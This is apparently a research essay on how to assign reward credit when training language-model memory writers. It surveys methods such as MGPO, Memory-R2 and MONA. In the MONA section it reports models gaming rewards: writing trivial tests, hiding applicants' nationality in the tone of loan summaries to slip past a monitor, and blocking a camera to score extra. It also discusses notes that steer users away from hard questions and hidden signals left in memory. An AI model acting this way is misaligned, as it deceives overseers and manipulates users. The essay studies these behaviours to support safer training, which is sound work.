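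$$\sum_{k=t}^{N} \bigl[F(k,k) - F(k-1,k)\bigr]$$

This sum credits each write only for the task in its own session. Y raises the chance of answering the second question from 0.3 to 0.8, but the sum never includes that improvement, because by the second session Y is part of the old memory and the rule subtracts the 0.8 as inherited utility. Unlike a harmless baseline, this subtracted value depends on the first write, so the rule penalizes a note for already being useful when the second session begins.

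A writer could avoid the penalty by making Y harder to use. Suppose the writer saves the same information in a shorthand that the reader can't interpret, then spells it out in the second session. The answers are as good as before, but $F(1,2)$ is now 0.3 instead of 0.8, so the credit rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The index gets its full 0.7 because it, too, is useless until the second write.

The last row shows the Memory Gain of the first write alone, before MGPO adds the gains of later writes. It covers both questions but assumes that nobody changes the memory after the first session. A developer might choose this rule to avoid crediting one write for gains that another produced. The rule correctly ranks Y above X but gives no credit for preparing a later write.

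### Deleting entries from the finished store

Under a deletion test, the reward for preparing the index depends on how the store tracks changes. If the writer completes the index as a new version of the same entry, deleting every version lowers the chance of answering the second question from 1.0 to 0.3, so the index earns 0.7. Hindsight Memory-PRM would then credit both the step that started the entry and the step that completed it. But the writer might instead copy the headings into a new entry and add the names there. Deleting the empty original would then change nothing, as with the note about Priya that survived in a summary, so the original would earn no credit.

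Like credit based on retrieval, these tests miss decisions to delete an entry, because nothing remains to test. A developer could measure the effect of deleting an outdated note by restoring it and rerunning the task, but only if the system kept a copy.

### Where credit stops

Fei and colleagues divide each conversation history into chunks of about ten turns and train on windows of at most five chunks. The writer finishes the window before the reader answers any questions, so a fact from the first chunk has to stay in memory through the writes for the next four. Training then updates the weights and moves to the next window, without going back to credit or blame writes from earlier windows.

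Within a window, the score for chunk $t$ is

$$s_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} p_k + 2\,o_t - 0.3\,g_t$$

Here $p_k$ is the average score on questions about chunk $k$, and $o_t$ is the credit for facts from chunk $t$ in questions that combine several chunks. The last term, $g_t$, penalizes excessive growth of the store. Fei and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so only $p_t$ remains from the sum. They argue that $o_t$ already accounts for delayed effects, without passing noisy later scores back to earlier writes.

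That argument holds for a fact that a later question in the window needs, but an empty index contains no fact to credit. Suppose the index raises the score on the next chunk's questions from 0.6 to 0.9. With $\gamma$ at 0, the next chunk gets credit for the whole improvement. The chunk in which the writer started the index gets none and may receive a penalty for the extra text. With $\gamma$ at 1, starting the index would also earn 0.3.

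With short credit, the trained writer still averaged 55.5 percent on benchmarks with four memory systems, compared with 47.7 percent for the base model. The gain includes the effect of an earlier stage in which the writer learned from a larger model, and Fei and colleagues didn't compare windows of different lengths. Still, a writer that learns to record names, dates and changes precisely will probably help with questions far beyond the window. Short credit mainly removes the incentive for preparation that looks useless at first.

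### Questions that never change

MGPO and the method of Fei and colleagues both fix the later questions in advance, so a note gets no credit for preventing a problem, for instance by prompting a reminder to have the contract signed.

Fixing the questions also removes the incentive to steer users toward easier questions, which is an incentive a developer may not want. Suppose the manager is about to ask a difficult question about costs, which the assistant would answer correctly with probability 0.4. A note about the costs would raise this to 0.6. A different note tells the assistant to steer her away from the subject, so she asks an easier question, which the assistant answers correctly with probability 0.9. The second note earns more credit with a live user, but if the original question is fixed, it leaves the probability at 0.4 and the note about costs earns more.

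### Shapley values and memories that never existed

Rewarding each write with the Shapley value of its entry changes the objective, because that value also reflects how useful the entry would be if some of the other entries were missing.

Suppose the store already contains the deadline, and the manager will ask for both the approver and the deadline. The writer can save one of two notes. The first gives the approver and repeats the deadline, so the reader succeeds with probability 0.8 whether or not it has the older entry. The second gives only the approver, but more clearly. Together with the older entry it raises the probability to 0.9, but alone it leaves it at 0.2, the same as with no memory or with only the older entry. The Shapley values of the two notes are

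$$\phi_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.8-0.2)+(0.8-0.2)\bigr] = 0.6$$

$$\phi_{\text{second}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.2-0.2)+(0.9-0.2)\bigr] = 0.35$$

The writer would learn to save the first note, although the second gives better answers with the current store. Leave-one-out credit would be higher for the second note, at 0.7, than for the first, at 0.6.

The preference for self-contained notes is reasonable if the retriever often misses the older entry. In this example, the first note is better if the retriever misses that entry more than one time in seven. But the Shapley formula gives the smaller memory half the weight no matter how rarely the reader encounters it. A developer concerned about unreliable retrieval could instead run the real retriever many times and reward the average result.

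### MONA: shortening the horizon on purpose

Some AI safety researchers deliberately narrow the reward because they are concerned about *reward hacking*, behavior that earns a high reward in a way the developer wouldn't want. When a hack takes several steps, each step may look harmless on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still find the combination because it passes later rewards back to earlier actions.

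Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It rewards each action with

$$r = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's actual consequences, and training passes no later reward back. The model can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the model then has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer with a single action, so the method doesn't prevent one-step reward hacking.

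The MONA experiments used three environments. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same scores for each step.

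The second environment closely resembles memory writing. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the Welsh applicant's summary described the finances favorably, while the English applicant's warned about low disposable income. The monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers switched the nationalities and nothing else, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on them.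 With MONA, the switch made almost no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

The third environment was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The episode was supposed to end after the first block, but an agent that blocked the camera's view could push in both. Agents were more likely to learn this trick when they were trained on rewards from further in the future, and with MONA's one-step horizon they didn't learn it. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, at some horizons the agent performed well without using the trick.

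The researchers designed all three environments to make a particular hack possible, so the results don't show how often such hacks occur in ordinary training. The monitor in the loan task mattered less than one might expect. In one experiment, the model hid the information even when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject.

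### Who approves a memory entry?

If MONA were applied to memory, it would reward the writer for a note's immediate gain plus an overseer's estimate of the note's later usefulness. If the overseer correctly predicted later gains of 0 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.7 for Z, the totals would be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the same as under the full counterfactual return. But the overseer has to recognize what the index is for. If the overseer predicted less than 0.6 for Z, the writer would learn to save Y instead.

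Approval could come more simply from a reader with fixed weights that tries later tasks with the new memory. Many memory researchers already score writes this way, but it would undo much of MONA's protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a model with fixed weights decide on the rewritten application, and used the result as approval. The model in training learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on nationality. A memory writer could still learn hidden signals that a fixed reader responds to.

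Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safer end, overseers predict how useful an action will be without watching what the model does next. At the other end, they observe the real outcome and calculate the same reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) likewise emphasizes that the guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. A memory critic trained on the results of deletion tests would fall in between, because it rates a write before anyone knows its consequences but has learned from the consequences of similar writes.

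The method can also prevent the model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. For this reason, they advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

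### Leaving out effects on the user

MONA cuts off all later rewards and replaces them with approval. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes only the rewards that come through a *delicate* part of the world, meaning one that is easy to manipulate and whose correct state is hard to specify. A person's political beliefs are one example.

Their method scores an action $a$ as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action $\bar{a}$:

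$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part under the default. In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. If the agent is scored as though the person stays on the path, pushing gains nothing, so it takes the long path. It can still use the short path if the person has already fallen in by accident.

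Holding the manager's question fixed has the same effect in the example about costs. The writer gets credit for a note that helps with the question the manager would have asked, but not for changing that question. A path-specific objective could be more selective than a recording. For example, a simulation could keep her opinions at their default but let the state of the contract change. A note that leads to a timely signature could then earn credit for preventing later problems, while a note that persuades her not to ask about costs would earn none.

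Such a simulation would be hard to build. The developer has to decide which parts of the user's situation are delicate and model how they affect everything else. Beyond a single step, experiments can't generally identify the required effects without further assumptions. A reminder also works by changing what the manager thinks about, so where to draw the line between helping and influencing is partly a moral decision.

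Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee a safe result. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on simulated recommendation systems whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but they still changed, as they did even with random recommendations. Similarly, an assistant that remembers a user's opinions and repeats them might reinforce those opinions even if training never rewarded it for doing so.

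The rule that ignores the second write in the office example similarly removes the credit a note earns by changing what the writer does later. This would be useful if the concern were that a writer might leave hidden instructions for its future self, but it also removes the reward for starting an index.

### Selection can bring the longer horizon back

A short reward horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior if developers also select among trained models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with an agent that played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its current reward by 0.5 but lowered its next reward by 1. Training counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with a basic algorithm it nearly always did.

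The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The reward formula was still myopic, but cooperating agents tended to be in a better position when the researchers compared them, so selection favored them.

Krueger and colleagues identified two ways this can happen. Selection may measure results over a longer period than training does. It may also benefit from a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move and is now getting the benefit. The correlation can matter even without selection among agents. When Q-learning, a standard method, was also set to count only the current reward, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs.

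A memory developer could accidentally cause the same problem by training several writers on immediate gain alone, then keeping copies of whichever does best over nine sessions. The training favors X, but the comparison favors any writer that happens to start and complete indexes. The effect would probably be small, because choosing once among a few finished models is much weaker selection than repeated copying. It would grow if the developer repeated the cycle many times.

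At the end of each window, Fei and colleagues select the best of eight finished memory stores and discard the rest. They choose it by its score in that window, so the selection doesn't directly reward preparation for the next one. All eight new attempts then start from the chosen store, so its quality largely cancels out when training compares them. The stores diverge within a window, however, so an attempt may do well on the fourth chunk because of notes from the first, and training will then reinforce what it wrote for the fourth. If the writer has a general habit of keeping lists, this could strengthen the habit indirectly, much like the correlation in the prisoner's dilemma. The effect should be weaker for memory because the writer can read its store, whereas the agent in the game couldn't observe its previous move.

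Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's preparation benefited another. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most of the simple tests, but it didn't work well in a simulated recommendation system. The equivalent for memory would be to give each writer a store that another writer had prepared. Writers would have less to gain from their own preparation, but would also get less practice at building on their own notes.

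### When narrowing is worth the cost

Credit rules that narrow the writer's rewards by accident add little safety to make up for what is lost. Summing immediate gains discourages openly useful notes and rewards shorthand that only the writer can interpret, which makes the memory store harder to check. Deletion tests may give an index no credit but still reward a hidden signal if removing it changes the reader's answer.

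Deliberate narrowing is easier to justify, but how much is lost depends on which effects the developer leaves out. Holding the later questions fixed removes the writer's incentive to steer users and still gives it credit for saving and organizing information. The main loss is the reward for useful reminders and similar interventions. Ignoring the writer's later decisions loses more, because lists, indexes and summaries become useful largely through later additions.

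An overseer's approval could restore some of that lost reward. People can easily see why an index of approvers might help, so little may be lost when memory is in plain language. But nobody can reliably predict which of several hundred facts a user will need in six months. Rewards from later tasks provide information about this that an overseer doesn't have.

The loan experiment is still a good reason for caution. It involved only two steps and no persistent store, but a memory writer trained with a fixed reader has the same opportunity to hide information in text that looks harmless. Developers can check for this without shortening the horizon by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a person's nationality, letting the writer process the sessions again, and seeing whether the reader's decisions change. This check only finds signals about details that someone thought to test. For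 an assistant that helps organize an office move, such checks and fixed questions are probably enough. If the memory will influence loans or what people believe, undetected signals could do much more harm, and it may be worth accepting less useful memory to reduce the incentive to create them.

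## What trained writers do when credit reaches further ahead

A reward that covers later sessions may not change what the writer does, because training may be too noisy for the writer to learn from that reward. *Learning What to Remember* tests this most directly, by training the same writer with several credit rules and checking how its rewrites affect the current task and later ones.

### Four kinds of credit for one writer

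The writer is a model with 8 billion weights, and the reader has 14 billion weights that stay fixed. They work on SciREX, a collection of scientific papers. The writer goes through a paper in parts of up to 1,024 tokens and keeps at most 256 tokens of memory. For each part, the reader uses the memory and the text to extract *entities* (such as a method or a data set) and *relations* (pairs of entities that belong to the same reported result).

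SciREX includes labels for the correct entities and relations. The researchers assigned each label to the earliest part of the paper by which the necessary information had appeared, so the parts have their own tasks with known answers. They compared four kinds of credit:

- Final-score credit rewards the writer for the score on the whole paper.
- Ordinary credit gives each rewrite the system's actual scores on the current part and all later ones.
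- Current-target credit adds up each rewrite's improvement on its own part. This is the "Myopic" rule, which penalizes a note for already being useful when the next part begins.
- Full counterfactual credit is MGPO's reward, the ordinary return minus the inherited utility.

Only the writer trained with full counterfactual credit consistently beat a reader without memory at extracting both entities and relations. Its advantage was clearest in *precision*, the share of extracted items that are correct, when the evidence for an item lay in distant parts of the paper. *Recall*, the share of correct items that the reader found, differed less.

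The comparison with current-target credit suggests that rewarding later effects matters, but in this experiment a long horizon was not enough by itself. Ordinary credit reaches as far ahead as full credit and has the same average update before the practical adjustments to training, so the horizon can't explain the gap between them. That gap presumably reflects noise or other effects of the baseline on learning.

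Final-score credit is harder to compare with the rest because it used labels for the whole paper instead of separate labels for each part. The error bars for all four come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the writers.

### Better extraction from much shorter notes

The main results on SciREX, with the same 14-billion-weight reader throughout, were as follows. F1 here combines precision and recall.

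| Memory given to the reader | Average length in tokens | Entity F1 | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| From the untrained writer | 202 | 37.8 | 15.5 |
| From MemAgent | 64 | 50.9 | 24.9 |
| From MGPO with groups of eight attempts | 72 | 45.5 | 20.1 |
| From MGPO | 43 | 51.3 | 26.5 |

The reader did worse with the untrained writer's notes than with no memory. Training shortened the notes by 78.7 percent, although the reward contains no penalty for length. It also raised the precision of the extracted relations from 10.0 to 20.8 percent, while recall rose only from 34.0 to 36.8 percent. The writer seems to have learned mainly to leave out material that led the reader to report false relations.

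MemAgent, an earlier system, learns from the outcome reward alone. Its scores differ from MGPO's by 0.4 points for entities and 1.6 for relations, and MGPO's scores had standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.3 over four evaluations. MemAgent was also at a disadvantage because it trained with a different reader. A single shared score can therefore produce a good memory writer too, and the poor result for final-score credit may depend on its implementation.

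The fourth row of the table uses the same credit rule as the last row, but compares eight attempts at each document instead of subtracting a running average. It scored about 6 points lower on both measures and took 142 hours of processor time instead of 27. The choice of training algorithm can evidently matter as much as the credit rule.

The trained writer also helped readers it hadn't trained with, so what it learned wasn't specific to one reader. All six tested readers, from four model families, extracted entities and relations better with its notes than without memory. For example, entity F1 rose from 38.3 to 46.6 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 34.5 to 41.5 for Llama 3.1.

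The benefit of training was much smaller on unfamiliar documents. On a set of website privacy policies, the trained writer reached an entity F1 of 39.2 and a relation F1 of 22.9, compared with 38.4 and 21.3 for the untrained writer. The trained writer's notes were still shorter, at 168 tokens compared with 241.

### Rewrites that cost something now

The result most relevant to planning comes from an analysis of individual rewrites. For each rewrite, the researchers ran the reader on the current part and on later parts, with the memory from before the change and with the memory from after it. This separates the rewrite's immediate effect from its later effects.

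With ordinary or current-target credit, rewrites often helped on the current part but hurt on later ones, or the reverse. With full credit, more rewrites helped on later parts, and fewer helped on the current part at the expense of later ones. The writer still made some rewrites that worsened the current result but improved later ones, often for several parts. Full credit allows these rewrites because gains on several later parts can outweigh a small loss on the current one.

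These results are the best available evidence that training can produce planning across sessions, but they apply to the rewrites as a whole rather than to any one rewrite. The reader's answers vary, so some rewrites will seem to hurt now and help later by chance. The other credit rules also produced rewrites with mixed effects, so the change in how often each kind occurred is stronger evidence of planning than the existence of such rewrites.

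Distraction is a more likely cause of the sacrifice than lack of space, since a note that matters later can mislead the reader about the current passage. The writer probably had enough space, because its notes averaged 43 tokens out of a possible 256, and lowering the limit to 64 reduced F1 scores by only about half a point. The experiment doesn't show whether a writer would give up scarce space for something it might need in a later session.

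In one paper from the test set, a note saved from the first part helped the reader with the fourth. The first part introduces OHEM, a method for training systems that recognize objects in images, and names the data sets used to test it. The writer saved the method together with one of those data sets, PASCAL VOC 2007, and left the note unchanged over the next three parts. The fourth part mentions OHEM and a software framework called Caffe, but not the data set. Without memory, the reader reported two relations involving Caffe, both wrong. With the note, it correctly paired OHEM with PASCAL VOC 2007.

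The parts of a paper are a simplified version of an assistant's sessions, though. The writer's instructions list methods, tasks, data sets and measures of performance as the things to look for. The office assistant has no such list when the manager mentions Priya in session 2.

A separate test on questions about long stories has the same limitation, because the writer received the question before it began reading. In that test, the trained writer did better than the untrained one on only some kinds of question.

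### Memory-R2: combining short and long comparisons

In Memory-R2, published in May 2026, Yan and colleagues train a single model on conversations divided into sessions, which is closer to an assistant's work. The model extracts facts and decides how to change the store, and it learns from two kinds of comparison.

In the *global* comparison, the writer makes 16 attempts at the whole conversation. After the last session, a reader with fixed weights answers questions using the final store. The reward for session 5 is the average score on questions whose evidence comes from session 5, minus a penalty if the store is too large.

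In the *local* comparison, the writer processes session 5 four times, each time starting from the store saved just before that session. The system immediately scores each resulting store on the same questions about session 5. The shared starting store keeps the comparison fair. The system does this for about half the sessions, chosen at random, because repeating all of them would take too much computation.

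Suppose the office assistant saves the signing deadline in session 5 and overwrites it in session 7. The local comparison rewards session 5 for saving the deadline, but the global comparison penalizes session 5 because the deadline is missing at the end. Session 7, which caused the loss, is penalized only if one of its own questions also needs the deadline. The global reward therefore measures whether a fact survives, rather than everything a write does to later tasks. An empty index of approvers would earn nothing directly from either comparison, because it contains no evidence for any question.

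Yan and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the results on LoCoMo:

| Version | F1 | Answers graded correct (%) | Required evidence missing from the store (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.67 | 87.10 | 6.72 |
| Standard GRPO, without local comparisons | 46.62 | 82.76 | 10.20 |
| No gradual lengthening of the conversations | 24.12 | 45.99 | 46.50 |

Local comparisons raised F1 by about 3 points. Randomness in evaluation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, as the full method's score had a standard deviation of 0.6 over three runs. But local comparisons score a session as soon as it ends, so they add credit with a shorter reach, and the gain isn't evidence for credit that reaches further ahead. They help because they are fairer and less noisy, while the global comparisons still give the writer some reward for preserving facts until the end.

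The last row shows the result when Yan and colleagues trained on 32 sessions from the start, instead of increasing gradually from 8, with the same amount of computation. F1 on the validation conversation rose to 0.47, then fell to 0.27. The share of missing evidence rose from below 10 percent to more than 70 percent. They attribute this to early mistakes that spread from session to session and ruin the store.

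Both versions use the same reward and end with conversations of the same length, so the difference comes from how the writer was trained up to that length. A reward that covers 32 sessions can fail completely if the writer hasn't first learned to keep a reliable store over 8. As the training conversations grew longer, accuracy kept improving on questions about dates and questions that combine several facts. The longer conversations may have taught the writer something new, but it had also trained for longer by then.

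### How well the results hold up

Nobody seems to have independently repeated the comparison of credit rules in *Learning What to Remember*. Xia and colleagues partly checked Memory-R2 by downloading the trained models and evaluating them with their own procedure. They found that 77.87 percent of answers were correct, compared with the reported 87.10 percent. For a version with a smaller reader, they found 71.26 percent, compared with the reported 80.99 percent.

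These differences of more than 9 points are larger than the effect of local comparisons in the original paper. Xia and colleagues didn't retrain the model without those comparisons, so the differences don't refute that effect. But they make it unsafe to compare memory systems using scores from different papers.

Results from other systems are mixed on how much long-range credit matters. The two adjustments to memory credit in *HiMPO* together added 1.7 percentage points for a smaller model and 3.2 for a larger one on the longest of the three kinds of task tested. The researchers see this as a sign that delayed credit matters more on longer tasks. However, they removed both adjustments at once, and only one passes credit backward to earlier rewrites.

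By contrast, Fei and colleagues used credit that reached only a short way ahead. Their writer averaged 55.5 percent, about the same as the 54.6 percent for Claude Opus 5, a much more general model from Anthropic. They consider differences of that size statistically insignificant. Current benchmarks may give little advantage to preparations that help much later.

### When the notes change the next task

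In both MGPO and Memory-R2, the later tasks are fixed before the writer begins. *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the closest published test of a writer that can influence what happens next. Its system plays a series of games against the same opponent, with a memory of at most 512 tokens. After each game, the writer reads a record of it and revises the memory. A player with fixed weights uses the new memory in the next game, and the record of that game becomes the writer's next input. The memory therefore affects both the result of the next game and what the writer reads afterward.

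The games are rock-paper-scissors and a simple form of poker. The opponents are language models with instructions to follow particular strategies, so the writer can improve the results by working out an opponent's habits. In poker, Cai and colleagues compared two rewards. One credited each revision with the result of the next game only, and the other with the total from all the remaining games in the series. Averaged over five games, the results in chips per game were:

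| Memory | Chips per game |
|---|---|
| None | −1.36 |
| Untrained writer | −0.23 |
| Writer rewarded for all later games | 0.61 |
| Writer rewarded for the next game only | 2.03 |

Here the shorter credit clearly worked better, and training with the longer credit often collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to chance in the later games, such as which cards the players receive. The cards can't be the whole explanation, because every attempt in a group was dealt the same ones. The remaining chance presumably came from the player's and opponent's decisions. They didn't test a version of the longer reward that subtracts inherited utility, so the experiment shows a problem only with one noisy form of long credit.

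The shorter reward also leaves out the later value of learning about an opponent. Suppose a note tells a poker player to raise with weak cards in the next game to find out whether the opponent folds easily. This may lose chips in that game but win more in later ones. Next-game credit penalizes such a note, whereas credit for all later games could reward it. The more successful writer therefore had no direct incentive to give up chips for information, and its results don't show that it did.

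Writers trained on series of five games still did better than those trained on series of two, and the gap grew over ten test games. This is probably because a longer series gives the writer more practice at revising its own earlier conclusions. As with the longer conversations in Memory-R2, the amount of experience a writer gets in one series is separate from how far ahead its reward reaches.

Cai and colleagues also had another model rewrite the poker notes in more natural English without changing their content. The average fell from 2.07 chips to 1.65, still far above the result without memory. Most of the benefit evidently came from the advice itself rather than from hidden signals, though the player did somewhat better with the original wording. A developer worried about hidden information in an assistant's memory could use the same test.

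Playing poker against a fixed strategy is still very different from helping an office manager whose questions depend on earlier help. In one variation, the opponent also had a memory and could adapt, and the average fell to 1.25 chips. But the writer faced this opponent only in testing, after its training had ended, so it never trained with anyone who learned from its behavior.

Other researchers reward language agents over repeated attempts at a task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) has an agent write a reflection after each attempt and carry it into the next. A discount factor determines how much credit an attempt receives for later ones, and a factor of 0 gives it none. *MAGE* (2026) uses a similar factor but rewards each attempt for its improvement over the one before. Both methods reward the acting agent for preparing for later attempts. But when one model both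 acts and writes reflections, its success may come from bolder early attempts rather than better notes, so that success is weak evidence about memory writing on its own.

### Habit or planning

The MGPO writers trained with different credit rules all started from the same model, so they began with the same tendency, if any, to leave useful notes. If they differ in which rewrites they make, training is the likely cause. A trained writer may still be following a habit, such as pairing a method with a data set, without predicting what a later passage will need.

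The design makes this plausible. The writer receives only its instructions, the old memory and the current part of the paper. These don't show how many parts remain, so the writer has no direct way to stop preparing when the paper is about to end. Habitually writing durable notes would earn high credit on average.

A better test would tell the writer how many sessions remain and vary that number in training. For the office assistant, starting an index of approvers is worthwhile if ten sessions remain but useless in the last one. A writer that starts the index in the first case and skips it in the second would be adjusting to the number of sessions left, which a fixed habit can't explain. Even then, it might be following a learned rule about that number, and researchers would have to examine the model's internal computations to find out whether it represents the later questions.
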